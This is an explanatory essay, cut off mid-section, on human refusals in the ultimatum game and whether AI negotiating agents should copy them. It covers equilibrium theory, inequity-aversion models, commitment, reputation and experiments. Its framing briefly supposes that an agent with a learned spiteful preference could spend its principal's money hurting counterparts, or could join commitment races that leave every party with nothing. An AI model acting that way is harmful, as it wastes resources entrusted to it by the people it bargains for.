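# Should AI agents copy human rules for refusing unfair offers? Commitment value, exploitability and spite

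## The ultimatum game and human refusals of unfair offers

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which one player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. The responder can accept the split or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) describes a responder in that experiment who refused an offer of 1.20 marks out of 4, giving up 1.20 marks and costing the proposer 2.80.

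An AI agent that negotiates a price or a contract faces the same kind of choice, but its principal, the person or organisation it bargains for, bears the cost of every refusal. People with a reputation for refusing bad offers tend to get better ones, which is a reason to build the habit into the agent. Whether the habit would work for an agent as it does for a person depends a good deal on exactly what the habit is.

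### Why a money-maximiser accepts any positive offer

Henrich (2000) gives the example of a $20 ultimatum game played in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about her own payoff accepts an offer of $1, because she gets nothing if she refuses. A proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $19. Reasoning backward from the last move in this way yields the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

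A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, and many splits meet that condition. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) analyse a pie of 40 units in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. The proposer offers a whole number from 1 to 40, and the responder sets a rejection threshold, the smallest share she will accept. Suppose she sets 20 and he offers 20. He would get nothing by offering less and would keep fewer units by offering more. She would lose the deal by raising her threshold and would still get 20 by lowering it. Neither can gain, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to all forty splits, even the one that gives the responder the whole pie, because when her threshold is 40 the proposer gets nothing whatever he offers.

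Only the split with an offer of 1 is also subgame perfect. A responder with a threshold of 20 plans to refuse an offer of 5, but if she wants only money, she would take it once it was made. A proposer who knows that she wants only money has no reason to believe her threat unless she can bind herself beforehand or has a reputation to protect.

That argument assumes players who reason their way to an answer. Gale and his co-authors also simulated players who learn by trial and error, in large populations where strategies that earn more than average become more common. With every strategy equally common at the start, offers settled at 9 units of the 40, a little over a fifth of the total. When the simulation added random mistakes, the result depended on who made more of them. The usual offer ended at 7 or 9 units if responders erred at least as often as proposers, but fell to 1 if responders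 erred far less often. Offers can stay high because responders who refuse low offers lose almost nothing once few proposers make them, so learning barely weakens the habit of refusing. Generous offers can therefore arise without any taste for fairness. The simulations match refusals less well, since refusals almost never happen once the populations have settled but are common in the laboratory.

### What people do

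Across 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek and colleagues found a mean offer of 40.4% of the sum and a mean refusal rate of 16.2%. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) pooled nine experiments with 875 observations. In these, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and about 4% were below 20%. Responders refuse shares under 25% with very high probability, according to Fehr and Fischbacher's *The nature of human altruism*. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum results from 29 countries, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less.

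The 16% refusal rate depends as much on how stingy the proposers were as on how strict the responders were. The same responders would refuse far more often if every offer were 15%, and hardly ever if every offer were an even split. In *Know your neighbor* (Sircar, Turley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 316 pairs of villagers in Sierra Leone, responders refused only eight offers, or under 3%. The researchers' interpretation is that proposers had a good sense of how little responders would accept. We can therefore infer very little from that rate about what the villagers would have done with a really bad offer.

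*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly. As responders gained experience, they refused low offers more often and accepted high ones more often, so refusals do not look like a beginner's error.

Refusal rates vary with stakes and culture. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer refusals as the sum grew and more in Asia than in the United States. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes experiments in Papua New Guinea where responders commonly refused offers of more than half. Responders also demanded significantly more when players divided a loss instead of a gain, according to *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 such studies.

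### From envy to a threshold

The most widely used formal account of these refusals is the one in Fehr and Schmidt's paper. They kept the assumption that people choose rationally and changed what people want. In their model some players have inequity aversion: they count being worse off than the other player as a cost, and being better off as a (usually smaller) cost. For a player who receives x while the other receives y, utility is

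U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

where a is the weight on being behind, often called envy, and b the weight on being ahead, often called guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than a.

Set the sum to 1 and let the responder's share be s, with s below one half. If she accepts, she has s and the proposer has 1 − s, so she trails by 1 − 2s and her utility is s − a(1 − 2s). If she refuses, both have nothing. There is no gap to resent, and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when

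s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ a / (1 + 2a).

With a = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%, and with a = 1 it is 1/3, or about 33%. If the offer is 30%, a responder with a = 0.5 accepts because accepting yields 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10, while a responder with a = 1 refuses because accepting would yield 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The threshold stays below one half however large a becomes, and guilt does not affect responses to offers below an even split. The model implies that everyone accepts offers above an even split, which the Papua New Guinea refusals contradict.

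The value of a also determines when a responder who has less than the proposer will give up money to reduce the proposer's payoff. She will give up one dollar if that takes at least (1 + a)/a dollars from the proposer, which is three dollars when a = 0.5 and two when a = 1. Refusing a one-third offer takes two dollars from the proposer for each dollar the responder gives up, so a responder with a = 1 is indifferent between accepting and refusing it.

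The model also solves the credibility problem. A responder with a = 1 prefers to refuse a 20% offer even after receiving it, so her refusal is subgame perfect given her preferences, and she does not need to commit to it in advance.

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a rough mix of four types of people to fit the ultimatum experiments. The first three columns of the table show their mix. The other two are calculated from it for a purely selfish proposer who does not know which type he faces.

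| Envy weight a | Share of people | Rejection threshold | People who accept an offer of this size | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 60% | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% | 100% | 56% |

Even a proposer with no sense of fairness does best by offering a third of the sum. If every proposer made the offer that Fehr and Schmidt calculate as best for his type, responders would refuse only about 3% of offers, but they actually refuse 16%. Either real proposers misjudge the people they face or real responders are less consistent than those in the model, and probably both are true.

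The mix was calibrated to match known results. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled later estimates from 40 articles and found a mean envy weight of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. The formula then gives a threshold of 24%, with a range of roughly 19% to 28%, which is consistent with the observed cut-off of 20 to 25%.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this formula. Because it is nonlinear, a threshold computed from the average envy weight differs from the average of people's thresholds. In the four-type mix, the first is 31% and the second is 22%. The estimates also depend heavily on the task. Nunnari and Pozzi report a raw mean envy weight of 0.63 when researchers estimated it from games against another player, and 0.12 when a single person simply chose between allocations. Those weights imply thresholds of about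 28% and 10%. A good part of the measured envy therefore seems to be a reaction to how the other player behaved, which the basic model has no term for.

### Three ways to copy the human rule

An engineer who wants an agent to refuse "as people do" could mean several things by it, and the resulting agents would behave differently.

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, where the agent refuses anything below, say, 25% and accepts the rest. Experiments suggest different cut-offs. When Fehr and Fischbacher had responders state a threshold in advance, the average was about 3 units out of 10, and more than 4 when later proposers could see the responders' record. Asking for a threshold in advance itself makes people stricter. Oosterbeek and colleagues found refusal rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that did so than in studies where responders reacted to an actual offer. An agent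 with a written policy also sets its threshold in advance, so the stricter figures are arguably the ones to copy, if human thresholds should be copied at all.

Alternatively, the agent could imitate the distribution of human refusals. If it drew its threshold from the four-type mix, it would refuse an offer of 20% seven times in ten and an offer of 30% four times in ten. An agent that draws a new threshold for each offer is unpredictable from one deal to the next. If each agent instead draws one threshold and keeps it permanently, the agents are individually consistent but differ from one another, as people do. Either way, the target has to be the refusal rate at each size of offer. An agent that refused 16% of all offers at random, regardless of size, would match the human average without having a threshold. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against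 human behavioural distributions*, encountered this problem when testing language models and addressed it by presenting each model with a fixed schedule of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100.

The third possibility is that the agent has learned a preference, such as the Fehr-Schmidt utility function, which produces a refusal threshold that shifts with the circumstances. Suppose the responder's outside option, what she receives if there is no deal, rises from nothing to 40 points out of 100, while the proposer still gets nothing. Bin Tareaf used a payoff change like this to test whether models respond to incentives. An agent with a fixed 25% cut-off would accept 30 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. A money-maximiser would hold out for 40. An agent with a = 0.5 and no guilt would hold out for 45, because at 45 it still trails the proposer by 10 points, and that gap lowers its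 utility by 5, cancelling its gain over the outside option. In the ordinary game, the agents with the fixed cut-off and the learned preference would behave the same way.

The flexibility has a drawback, because a preference also applies outside the ultimatum game. An agent that will pay a dollar to take three from a richer party is inclined to do so in every transaction, even when nobody has made it an unfair offer.

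Copying human refusal rules raises three worries. First, an opponent who can predict the agent's threshold can exploit it by offering exactly that much, even when the agent considers an even split fair. Second, spite, an intrinsic motive to frustrate what someone else wants, could lead the agent to spend its principal's money on hurting a counterpart when doing so won't improve anyone's behaviour. Third, if each agent gains by binding itself to a minimum demand before the others do, they may enter a commitment race, in which they commit too early to demands that add up to more than there is to divide, and all get nothing.

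## How a known willingness to refuse changes the offer

Refusing a positive offer costs the responder money, so her willingness to refuse can help her only beforehand, by leading a proposer who knows about it to offer more. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate this with an ultimatum game over 4 euros, played in whole euros. A proposer who expects the responder to accept any positive amount offers her at most 1 euro. If he knows she has committed to refusing anything under 2 euros, he does best to offer 2, because he then keeps 2 euros instead of getting nothing.

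### The commitment argument

For the argument to work, the proposer has to know the responder's threshold before he makes his offer, believe that she will stick to it even though she would earn more by giving in, and raise his offer in response. A proposer who wants only money will raise it as long as the threshold leaves him something and he has nobody better to deal with. If all three conditions hold, the responder gains from a credible commitment, which is a restriction on her own later choices that others can see and believe.

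The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to create such a restriction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because he would still profit at $18,000 and the seller may well guess it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would now lose him $3,000, so he would really walk away, and a seller who has seen the contract can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

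People rarely sign contracts like that before an argument. Robert Frank, another economist, proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions have the same effect. Someone who gets angry at an insulting offer would rather have nothing than accept it, so her threat to refuse is credible without a contract. Her temper costs her money whenever she acts on it, but she can still gain overall if people notice it and treat her better. Envy in Fehr and Schmidt's model makes a threat credible in the same way, but the proposer has to know about it for it to change the offer.

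This leaves room for bluffing. A responder would do best if proposers thought she had a high threshold but she actually accepted any offer. As more responders bluff, a show of anger becomes less convincing. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect an endless contest between proposers, responders who will refuse, and responders who only appear willing to. Commitment can survive if proposers sometimes detect it, and there is some laboratory evidence that people can do so from a photograph.

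The resulting split need not be fair. In the 4-euro game, a responder known to refuse anything below 3 euros is offered 3. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a mafia boss who punishes people for bringing him too little money profits in the same way. They also note that a high threshold backfires when proposers can choose their partners, because they would rather deal with someone whose threshold is lower.

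### How visible a threshold has to be

Let visibility, v, be the probability that the proposer knows the responder's refusal policy before making the offer. Otherwise, the proposer offers a standard amount x. Suppose one responder refuses any offer below a threshold t, which is higher than x, and another accepts everything.

If the proposer knows the threshold, he offers t and the responder accepts. If he doesn't, he offers x and she refuses. Her expected payoff is therefore vt. The responder who accepts everything gets x from a proposer who doesn't know her policy and almost nothing from one who does, so she expects (1 − v)x. The threshold does better when

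vt > (1 − v)x, that is, when v > x / (t + x).

With a standard offer of 20% and a threshold of 40%, visibility has to exceed 0.2/0.6, or one third.

Accepting everything is a weak policy to compare against, though. A responder whose threshold is exactly 20% never loses a deal in this setup, and a proposer who knows her policy cannot get her to accept less, so she gets 20% whatever the visibility. The 40% threshold earns more than that only if visibility is above x/t, which is one half. The table gives the average share of the sum that each policy earns.

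| Visibility | Accepts everything | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 1/3 | 13% | 20% | 13% |
| 1/2 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 3/4 | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 40% |

When a proposer is unlikely to know an agent's refusal rule, most of the agent's protection comes from insisting on the going rate. Demanding more is risky because it helps only if the proposer knows about the demand before making the offer.

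The one-third figure assumes that a proposer who recognises an accept-everything responder offers her almost nothing. If he would still offer her 10%, the required visibility rises to 40%, and if he would offer her the usual 20%, it rises to one half. The calculation also assumes that a proposer who sees the 40% threshold always pays it. If half of such proposers took their business elsewhere, the required visibility would again be one half. For any given visibility, vt keeps growing with t, so by this formula a 90% threshold does better than a 40% one, which is a good reason to doubt that proposers would keep paying as the threshold rose.

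Finally, the formula treats the standard offer as fixed. If many responders refuse 20%, proposers will start to offer more, even to responders they know nothing about. Once they offer 40%, a responder loses nothing by having a 40% threshold. Evolutionary models can capture this feedback because they allow offers and thresholds to change together.

### Fairness through reputation

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) let successful strategies spread, as Gale and his co-authors did, but they also consider proposers who know something about the responder. Their first version of the game allows only two offers, high and low, both under half the total, and everyone plays both roles. "Reasonable" players offer low and accept low. "Fair" players offer high and refuse low. Others, who might be called lenient, offer high but would accept low.

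Suppose the high offer is 40% and proposers know nothing about responders. If there are only fair and reasonable players, the fair ones take over as long as the reasonable ones start at under 60% of the population. But if there are also lenient players, they earn exactly as much as fair players while everyone offers high, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, reasonable players can safely make low offers, and the population ends up with low offers that nobody refuses.

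Now suppose that people who normally offer high sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, which slightly lowers their average offer to her. Lenient players then earn slightly less than fair ones and die out instead of drifting up in number. If the reduction is 5% of the sum, fair players also win from a slightly worse start, when reasonable players make up as much as 65% of the population. The information matters mainly because it reduces what lenient players earn.

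Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold. Each played about 50 rounds in each role per generation and left offspring in proportion to earnings, and the offspring inherited their parent's strategy with small random changes. A fraction of the population heard about each accepted deal. A proposer offered the smaller of his usual amount and the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, but one time in ten he offered slightly less to see if she would accept it. When nobody heard about past deals, offers and thresholds fell close to zero. As the informed fraction grew, both rose towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. This result did not require the same two players to meet twice. In *Reward and punishment*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) reached a similar conclusion for a wider family of small games.

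The even split depends heavily on a rule that Nowak and his co-authors imposed. They allowed only strategies whose offer and threshold totaled no more than the whole sum, on the grounds that nobody should demand less as proposer than he expects as responder. Without that rule, they explain, proposers with perfect information would offer almost everything, because the responder would in effect set the offer. So the simulation supports the claim that reputation raises offers, but is much weaker evidence that offers should stop at half.

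Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt the model without the rule. They replaced gossip about past deals with a fixed probability that the proposer sees the responder's threshold, the visibility in the formula above. They let proposers evolve a standard offer for when they can't see the threshold and a maximum they will pay when they can. As visibility rose from zero, average thresholds rose, and standard offers rose too, because proposers who couldn't see the threshold now had to allow for refusals. At full visibility, responders held the power that proposers normally have. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that real offers would exceed half, because proposers can also commit themselves, and more easily.

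### When nobody can see the preference

Players in these simulations follow fixed strategies. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, players have preferences instead. They choose what they like best, but the money they earn determines which preferences spread. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* explains that the taste for refusing small offers prevailed in Güth and Yaari's model because players could observe each other's preferences.

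In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) thought this unrealistic, since every responder has a reason to pretend to be vengeful. In their model, players know how many vengeful people are in their group but not who they are. The sum is 2 units, and a proposer can offer either half of it or a small amount ε. Selfish responders accept either offer, while vengeful ones refuse ε. Everyone plays everyone else in the group twice, once as proposer and once as responder.

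Suppose a group has eight selfish and two vengeful players, and the unfair offer ε is 0.1, or 5% of the sum. Refusals are rare enough that everybody makes the unfair offer. As a responder, a selfish player collects 0.1 from each of the nine others, for a total of 0.9, while a vengeful player refuses and gets nothing. As a proposer, a vengeful player has his offer accepted by all eight selfish players, but a selfish player has only seven others who accept, since he doesn't play against himself. The extra deal is worth 1.9, so the vengeful player earns 15.2 overall and the selfish one 14.2. Vengeful players therefore multiply until refusals are so likely that everyone offers half.

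In a group of N people, the extra deal is worth 2 − ε and the refusals cost (N − 1)ε, so vengeance spreads from any starting point when N is below 2/ε. That means fewer than 20 people for an offer of 5%, and fewer than five for an offer of 20%, which real responders often refuse. Huck and Oechssler show that the result still holds in a large population if people interact in small enough groups, but a group of fewer than five is very small.

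The advantage is also purely relative. A selfish member of that group who turned vengeful would earn 0.9 less, and would gain relative to the others only because each of them would lose 1.9. This is closer to spite than to commitment. A relative advantage could help a trait spread, but it gives someone who only wants more money no reason to refuse.

More general results point the same way, with some complications. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that when players can observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. When they cannot, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game played for money, as Ely and Yilankaya had already shown in 2001. The 2007 paper also shows that when preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who changes strategy ends up worse off) is stable.

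In the ultimatum game, efficiency rules out actual refusals, since they waste the whole sum, but it doesn't determine how the sum should be split. The Nash condition allows fair splits too, because all forty splits in the previous section's 40-unit game are Nash equilibria. Only the split with an offer and a threshold of 1 is a strict equilibrium. If both are 20, for example, the responder can lower her threshold without losing anything. With hidden preferences, the theorem therefore guarantees stability only for the stingiest split, and the fairer ones remain open to the kind of drift that lenient players caused.

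The 2007 paper implies that when information is partial, even a rare signal can upset a strict equilibrium if it completely reveals the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that a signal carrying almost no information leaves all strict equilibria stable, however often players receive it. Seeing someone's policy clearly once in a while can therefore matter more than always having a vague impression of it.

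Players can also learn about each other by playing. Torsell studied a game in which two people make demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than is available. Kim and Lee had found that, in a related game, inequity aversion spread when players knew each other's type, but not when they were uncertain about it. In Torsell's version, partners play repeatedly and adjust to each other's past demands, and inequity-averse players take over the population. This result doesn't carry over directly to offers, because no one in the demand game hears an offer before deciding. But it suggests that experience with a partner can sometimes make up for not knowing their preferences.

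### Fairness without reputation

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues argue in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013) that fairness can evolve even if players learn nothing about one another. They simulated 100 players, each of whom played all the others. They varied how strongly earnings affected who reproduced (the intensity of selection) and how often a player switched to a completely random strategy (the mutation rate). With strong selection, offers and thresholds fell to nearly nothing. With weaker selection, many settings produced average offers of 30% to 50% and average thresholds of 20% to 35%, as in experiments.

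Rand and colleagues' explanation resembles Huck and Oechssler's. Suppose a player who offers and demands a third meets one who offers and demands a fifth. The stingier player accepts a third, and the fairer player keeps two thirds. When the stingier player offers a fifth, the fairer player refuses and neither gets anything. Over the two games, the fairer player earns twice as much. When mutations are rare, a new strategy usually competes against a single established one, so it succeeds by earning more than that opponent. They calculate that under very weak selection the most successful strategy is then to offer and demand a third. When mutations are frequent, every player faces a wide mix of opponents. Offering half then does best because it satisfies many different thresholds, and refusing any offer only loses money. At intermediate rates, the most common strategy falls between these two.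 For example, with an average of two mutants per generation of 100, it is to offer 37.5% and demand 25%.

If this is right, reputation isn't needed to explain why humans have thresholds for refusing offers. Those thresholds could have evolved without ever bringing anyone a better offer, so their existence would not be evidence that they work as commitments. Rand and his co-authors accept that reputation can produce fairness, but stress that it does so only if people expect enough future dealings and information about them spreads well.

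Akdeniz and van Veelen reran the simulation and concluded that most of the result comes from how it generates mutations. A completely random new threshold is 50% on average, so when a population's thresholds are low, mutations tend to raise them. When they limited each mutation to a change of at most 10 percentage points, offers and thresholds fell considerably, and the simulation matched the experiments only with much weaker selection. With selection that weak, a population's offers hardly depend on its thresholds, whereas real proposers seem to adjust to the responders around them. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise the same objection to the noisy simulations by Gale and his co-authors.

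They add that if refusing only did harm, the most common threshold should be zero and higher ones should be progressively rarer. In their pooled data from eight studies, more people had thresholds between 25% and 50% than below 25%. Rand and colleagues dispute parts of this. They report similar results with small mutations, and the most common strategy in their simulations, not just the average one, included a threshold above zero. The objection about mutations still seems strong, since with weak enough selection their model can produce almost any average up to one half. But the distribution of human thresholds shows only that something favoured refusal, which may not have been the prospect of better offers.

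### Reputation, commitment and the private, final game

Reputation and commitment are easy to confuse because both can lead a proposer to expect a refusal. A reputation is what others infer from a responder's past conduct, and it leaves her free to act differently next time. A commitment binds her now, whatever she did before. Suppose a responder turns down $20 out of $100 to look tough. If this raises her later offers from $20 to $40, she recovers the lost $20 after one more game and makes a profit after two. Because her refusal is an investment in later offers, she should stop refusing in the last game, whereas a committed responder would still refuse.

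The simulation by Nowak and his co-authors includes both commitment and reputation. Its players are committed because their thresholds never change during their lives, and reputation only makes those thresholds known. That is why Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to describe reputation as a channel of information that commitment needs. The distinction matters most for a responder who can change her mind. Even if proposers know every deal she has made, they may be wrong to expect her to refuse a low offer in her last one.

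In a private game, the proposer learns nothing about the responder beforehand. Visibility is zero, so he cannot respond to her threshold, however firmly she has bound herself to it. He may still make a good offer because responders in general tend to refuse bad ones, but she would get that offer even without a threshold of her own. In a final game, there are no later dealings that the outcome could affect. A threat that rests only on protecting a reputation is then no longer believable, although a visible contract or a visible temper would still make one believable. When a game is both private and final, refusing a low offer loses the money and gains nothing.

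People refuse low offers in such games anyway. A popular explanation is that humans evolved in small groups where someone was always watching, and their instincts misfire among strangers. Fehr and Henrich (2003) reject this explanation in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation*, partly because people adjust readily to the prospect of meeting again. In one experiment, players contributed to a common fund and could punish each other. They gave 95% of their money when they stayed in the same group and between 60% and 70% when they met only once, which shows that people can tell the two situations apart. This is less damaging to Frank's account, because a temper that vanished whenever nobody was watching would be a poor commitment.

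## What experiments show about why people refuse

Experiments that change one feature of the ultimatum game at a time show that most people don't refuse low offers only to protect a reputation or out of blind temper. People protecting a reputation would stop refusing once nobody could learn of the refusal, while people acting out of blind temper would refuse regardless of who could learn of it or whether the proposer lost any money.

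### Showing proposers a responder's record

Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether proposers react to a responder's record, and whether responders realise that they do. Participants played two series of ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, with a new partner in every game. In one series, proposers could see how their current responder had behaved in earlier games, while in the other they knew nothing about the responder. Before each game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept.

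When the private series came first, the average threshold rose from about 3 units to more than 4 as soon as records became visible, and proposers then had to raise their offers. When the visible series came first, thresholds fell as soon as the records disappeared. Of 94 responders, 82% set a higher average threshold in the visible series, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant. Fehr and Henrich, describing the same experiment, add that no responder showed a statistically significant decrease in threshold with a visible record.

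Most people therefore understand that looking tough benefits them. But if a threshold is 4 when future proposers will hear of a refusal and 3 when they won't, reputation accounts for only about a quarter of the threshold.

A private refusal can still affect what the proposer does next. Fehr and Fischbacher also ran ten rounds in which ten proposers met a different responder each time. Proposers who had just had an offer refused raised their next one by 7% of the sum. The higher offer went to a different responder from the one who had given up money by refusing, so this effect gives a selfish responder no reason to refuse.

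### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

Frank's account suggests that anger makes people ignore the cost of refusing, and researchers have used the impunity game to find out how far it does. The responder can turn down her share, but the proposer keeps his either way. Refusing costs her money, widens the gap between them and punishes nobody, so neither inequity aversion nor a wish to punish can explain a refusal.

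Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, studied the impunity game, where a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer's earnings don't change. They found that 30% to 40% of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer never learned of the refusal. The researchers concluded that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences, and that this keeps their behaviour consistent enough to sustain a reputation over time.

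Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They worried that proposers make more unfair offers when they have nothing to lose, so that responders in the impunity game get used to them. Yamagishi's team had dealt with this partly by controlling which offers responders saw, but that could make responders doubt that a real proposer stood to gain. Buskens and colleagues instead told only the responders which game they were playing. Their 156 students played 48 games each, half ultimatum and half impunity, and changed partners after every game. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split, and learned only their total score at the end.

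Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game, where anger after an unfair offer averaged 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Facial sensors on four responders per session picked up slightly more frowning after unfair offers, but frowning did not predict refusal. The emotion ratings are weaker evidence than the refusal rates, because people gave them only after all 48 games.

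Both teams found that people refuse less when refusing takes nothing from the proposer, and *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the same for offers of 30% or less. The impunity rate was about half the ultimatum rate in Yamagishi's experiments, but only a fifth of it in the later experiment by Buskens and colleagues. Yamagishi's team had blamed the low rates in some earlier impunity experiments on instructions that avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still saw few refusals. Their proposers were also more believable, so a fifth is probably closer to the true ratio for people who think they are dealing with a real person.

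Someone who refuses in an impunity game may still care what others think of her. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) suspected that responders in the private version had felt watched by the experimenters, who handled their answer envelopes. The team had 427 students in China draw envelopes at random, decide in a separate cubicle and drop the sealed envelopes into a ballot box. Most envelopes offered 2 yuan out of 10. An experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched some of the students.

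When an experimenter was watching, 59.2% of responders refused the 2 yuan if the proposer would hear of it, and 58.3% refused if he wouldn't. When nobody was watching, 52.6% refused if the proposer would hear of it. The rate fell to 31.3% only when neither the proposer nor the experimenters could know. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for reputation and the remaining refusals to negative emotion.

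The first part of that is doubtful, because a proposer who hears that an anonymous stranger turned down his offer learns nothing he could use for or against her later. People who refuse in that situation may simply want him to know they disapprove. The 31.3% figure is also a doubtful measure of pure anger. The proposers were fictitious, and 2 yuan was worth only about 30 US cents, so refusing as a gesture cost little. When the students in the fully private group said how they would respond to every possible split, 26% would have turned down 9 yuan out of 10, which resentment at a stingy offer can't explain.

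The impunity game is also a poor test of whether refusals work as commitments. To get a better offer, a responder needs the proposer to believe that she will refuse when refusing costs him money. In the impunity game her refusal costs him nothing, so he can ignore a threat to refuse. A responder who always refuses unfair offers in the ultimatum game therefore loses no bargaining power by never refusing them in the impunity game. The low refusal rate of 6.5% is evidence against the idea that people refuse out of anger regardless of the consequences, but it is consistent with anger that makes them want the proposer to suffer and fades when they can't make that happen.

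### What the proposer could have done instead

In Fehr and Schmidt's basic model, only the two players' payoffs matter. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, kept those payoffs fixed and varied the proposer's alternatives. Responders considered an offer of 2 units that left the proposer with 8. Depending on the game, the proposer could have chosen an even split, a split that favoured the responder, or one that gave the responder nothing, or the proposer had no alternative.

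The table shows how many responders refused the 8/2 split. In the first version, they believed a proposer had picked it. In the second, they knew a coin flip would decide the split. In the third, they played two games with one real partner and then two with another, and everyone in the session heard about the first two games before the switch.

| Alternative to the 8/2 split | Proposer chooses | Coin flip decides | Proposer chooses, others hear the result |
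|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| None | 14% | 22% | 49% |

The basic model predicts the same refusal rate in every row, but people refused an offer of 2 units four times as often when the proposer had passed over an even split as when he'd had no choice. When a coin flip decided the offer, the refusal rate in the first row dropped by more than a third. Much of the apparent envy in the ordinary game is therefore a response to the proposer's choice.

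Reputation made a significant difference only in the last row, where it raised refusals from 14% to 49%. Most of these refusals came in the first game with a new partner, when 74% and 62% refused, compared with 42% and 17% in the second game. Güney and Newell suggest that people were signalling what they would accept next time. The lack of a significant effect in the other rows seems at odds with Fehr and Fischbacher's result, but the designs may explain this. Fehr and Fischbacher compared the same people with and without a visible record and measured the exact minimum they would accept, while Güney and Newell compared different groups on a single offer that many people already refused. If reputation raised someone's minimum from 3 to 4, they would refuse an offer of 2 either way, so the change would not show up in a test that used only that offer.

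Offers from machines fit the same pattern. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, people refuse significantly less often when they believe they are playing against a computer. This changes more than a coin flip does. A coin has no intentions, but a human proposer still collects the larger share when it lands his way. If the opponent is a computer, there may be nobody to fall behind and nobody to punish. (People who think their answers will train an AI are a different case, since they may refuse in order to teach it something.)

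Responders also consider whether refusing will punish the proposer. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr in which one proposer made a single offer to several responders at once. If at least one accepted, the proposer kept his share and one of those who had accepted, picked at random, got the rest. A responder could therefore punish a greedy proposer only if everyone else refused too. Responders refused offers of 20% about 80% of the time when alone with the proposer, but only 15% of the time when there were five of them. The responders' average share fell from about 40% with one responder to 20% with two and 15% with five. Responders who expected all the others to refuse rejected offers as often as people in the two-player game.

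When people decide the lowest offer they will accept, they seem to consider whether refusing will hurt the proposer, so they accept less when someone else is likely to take the deal. This spares them a futile sacrifice, but it also lets proposers facing several responders safely offer less, which seriously limits the commitment argument.

### Binding oneself before the offer

In all these experiments, proposers had to guess what a responder would refuse. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) instead let responders bind themselves openly, much as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena, Germany, were paired with new partners to divide 12 euros in whole euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so 10 euros were lost.

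A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder set a threshold that the proposer couldn't see. Another third played a version in which the responder first chose a binding minimum and the proposer saw it. The rest played a version in which both players chose binding minimums at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer.

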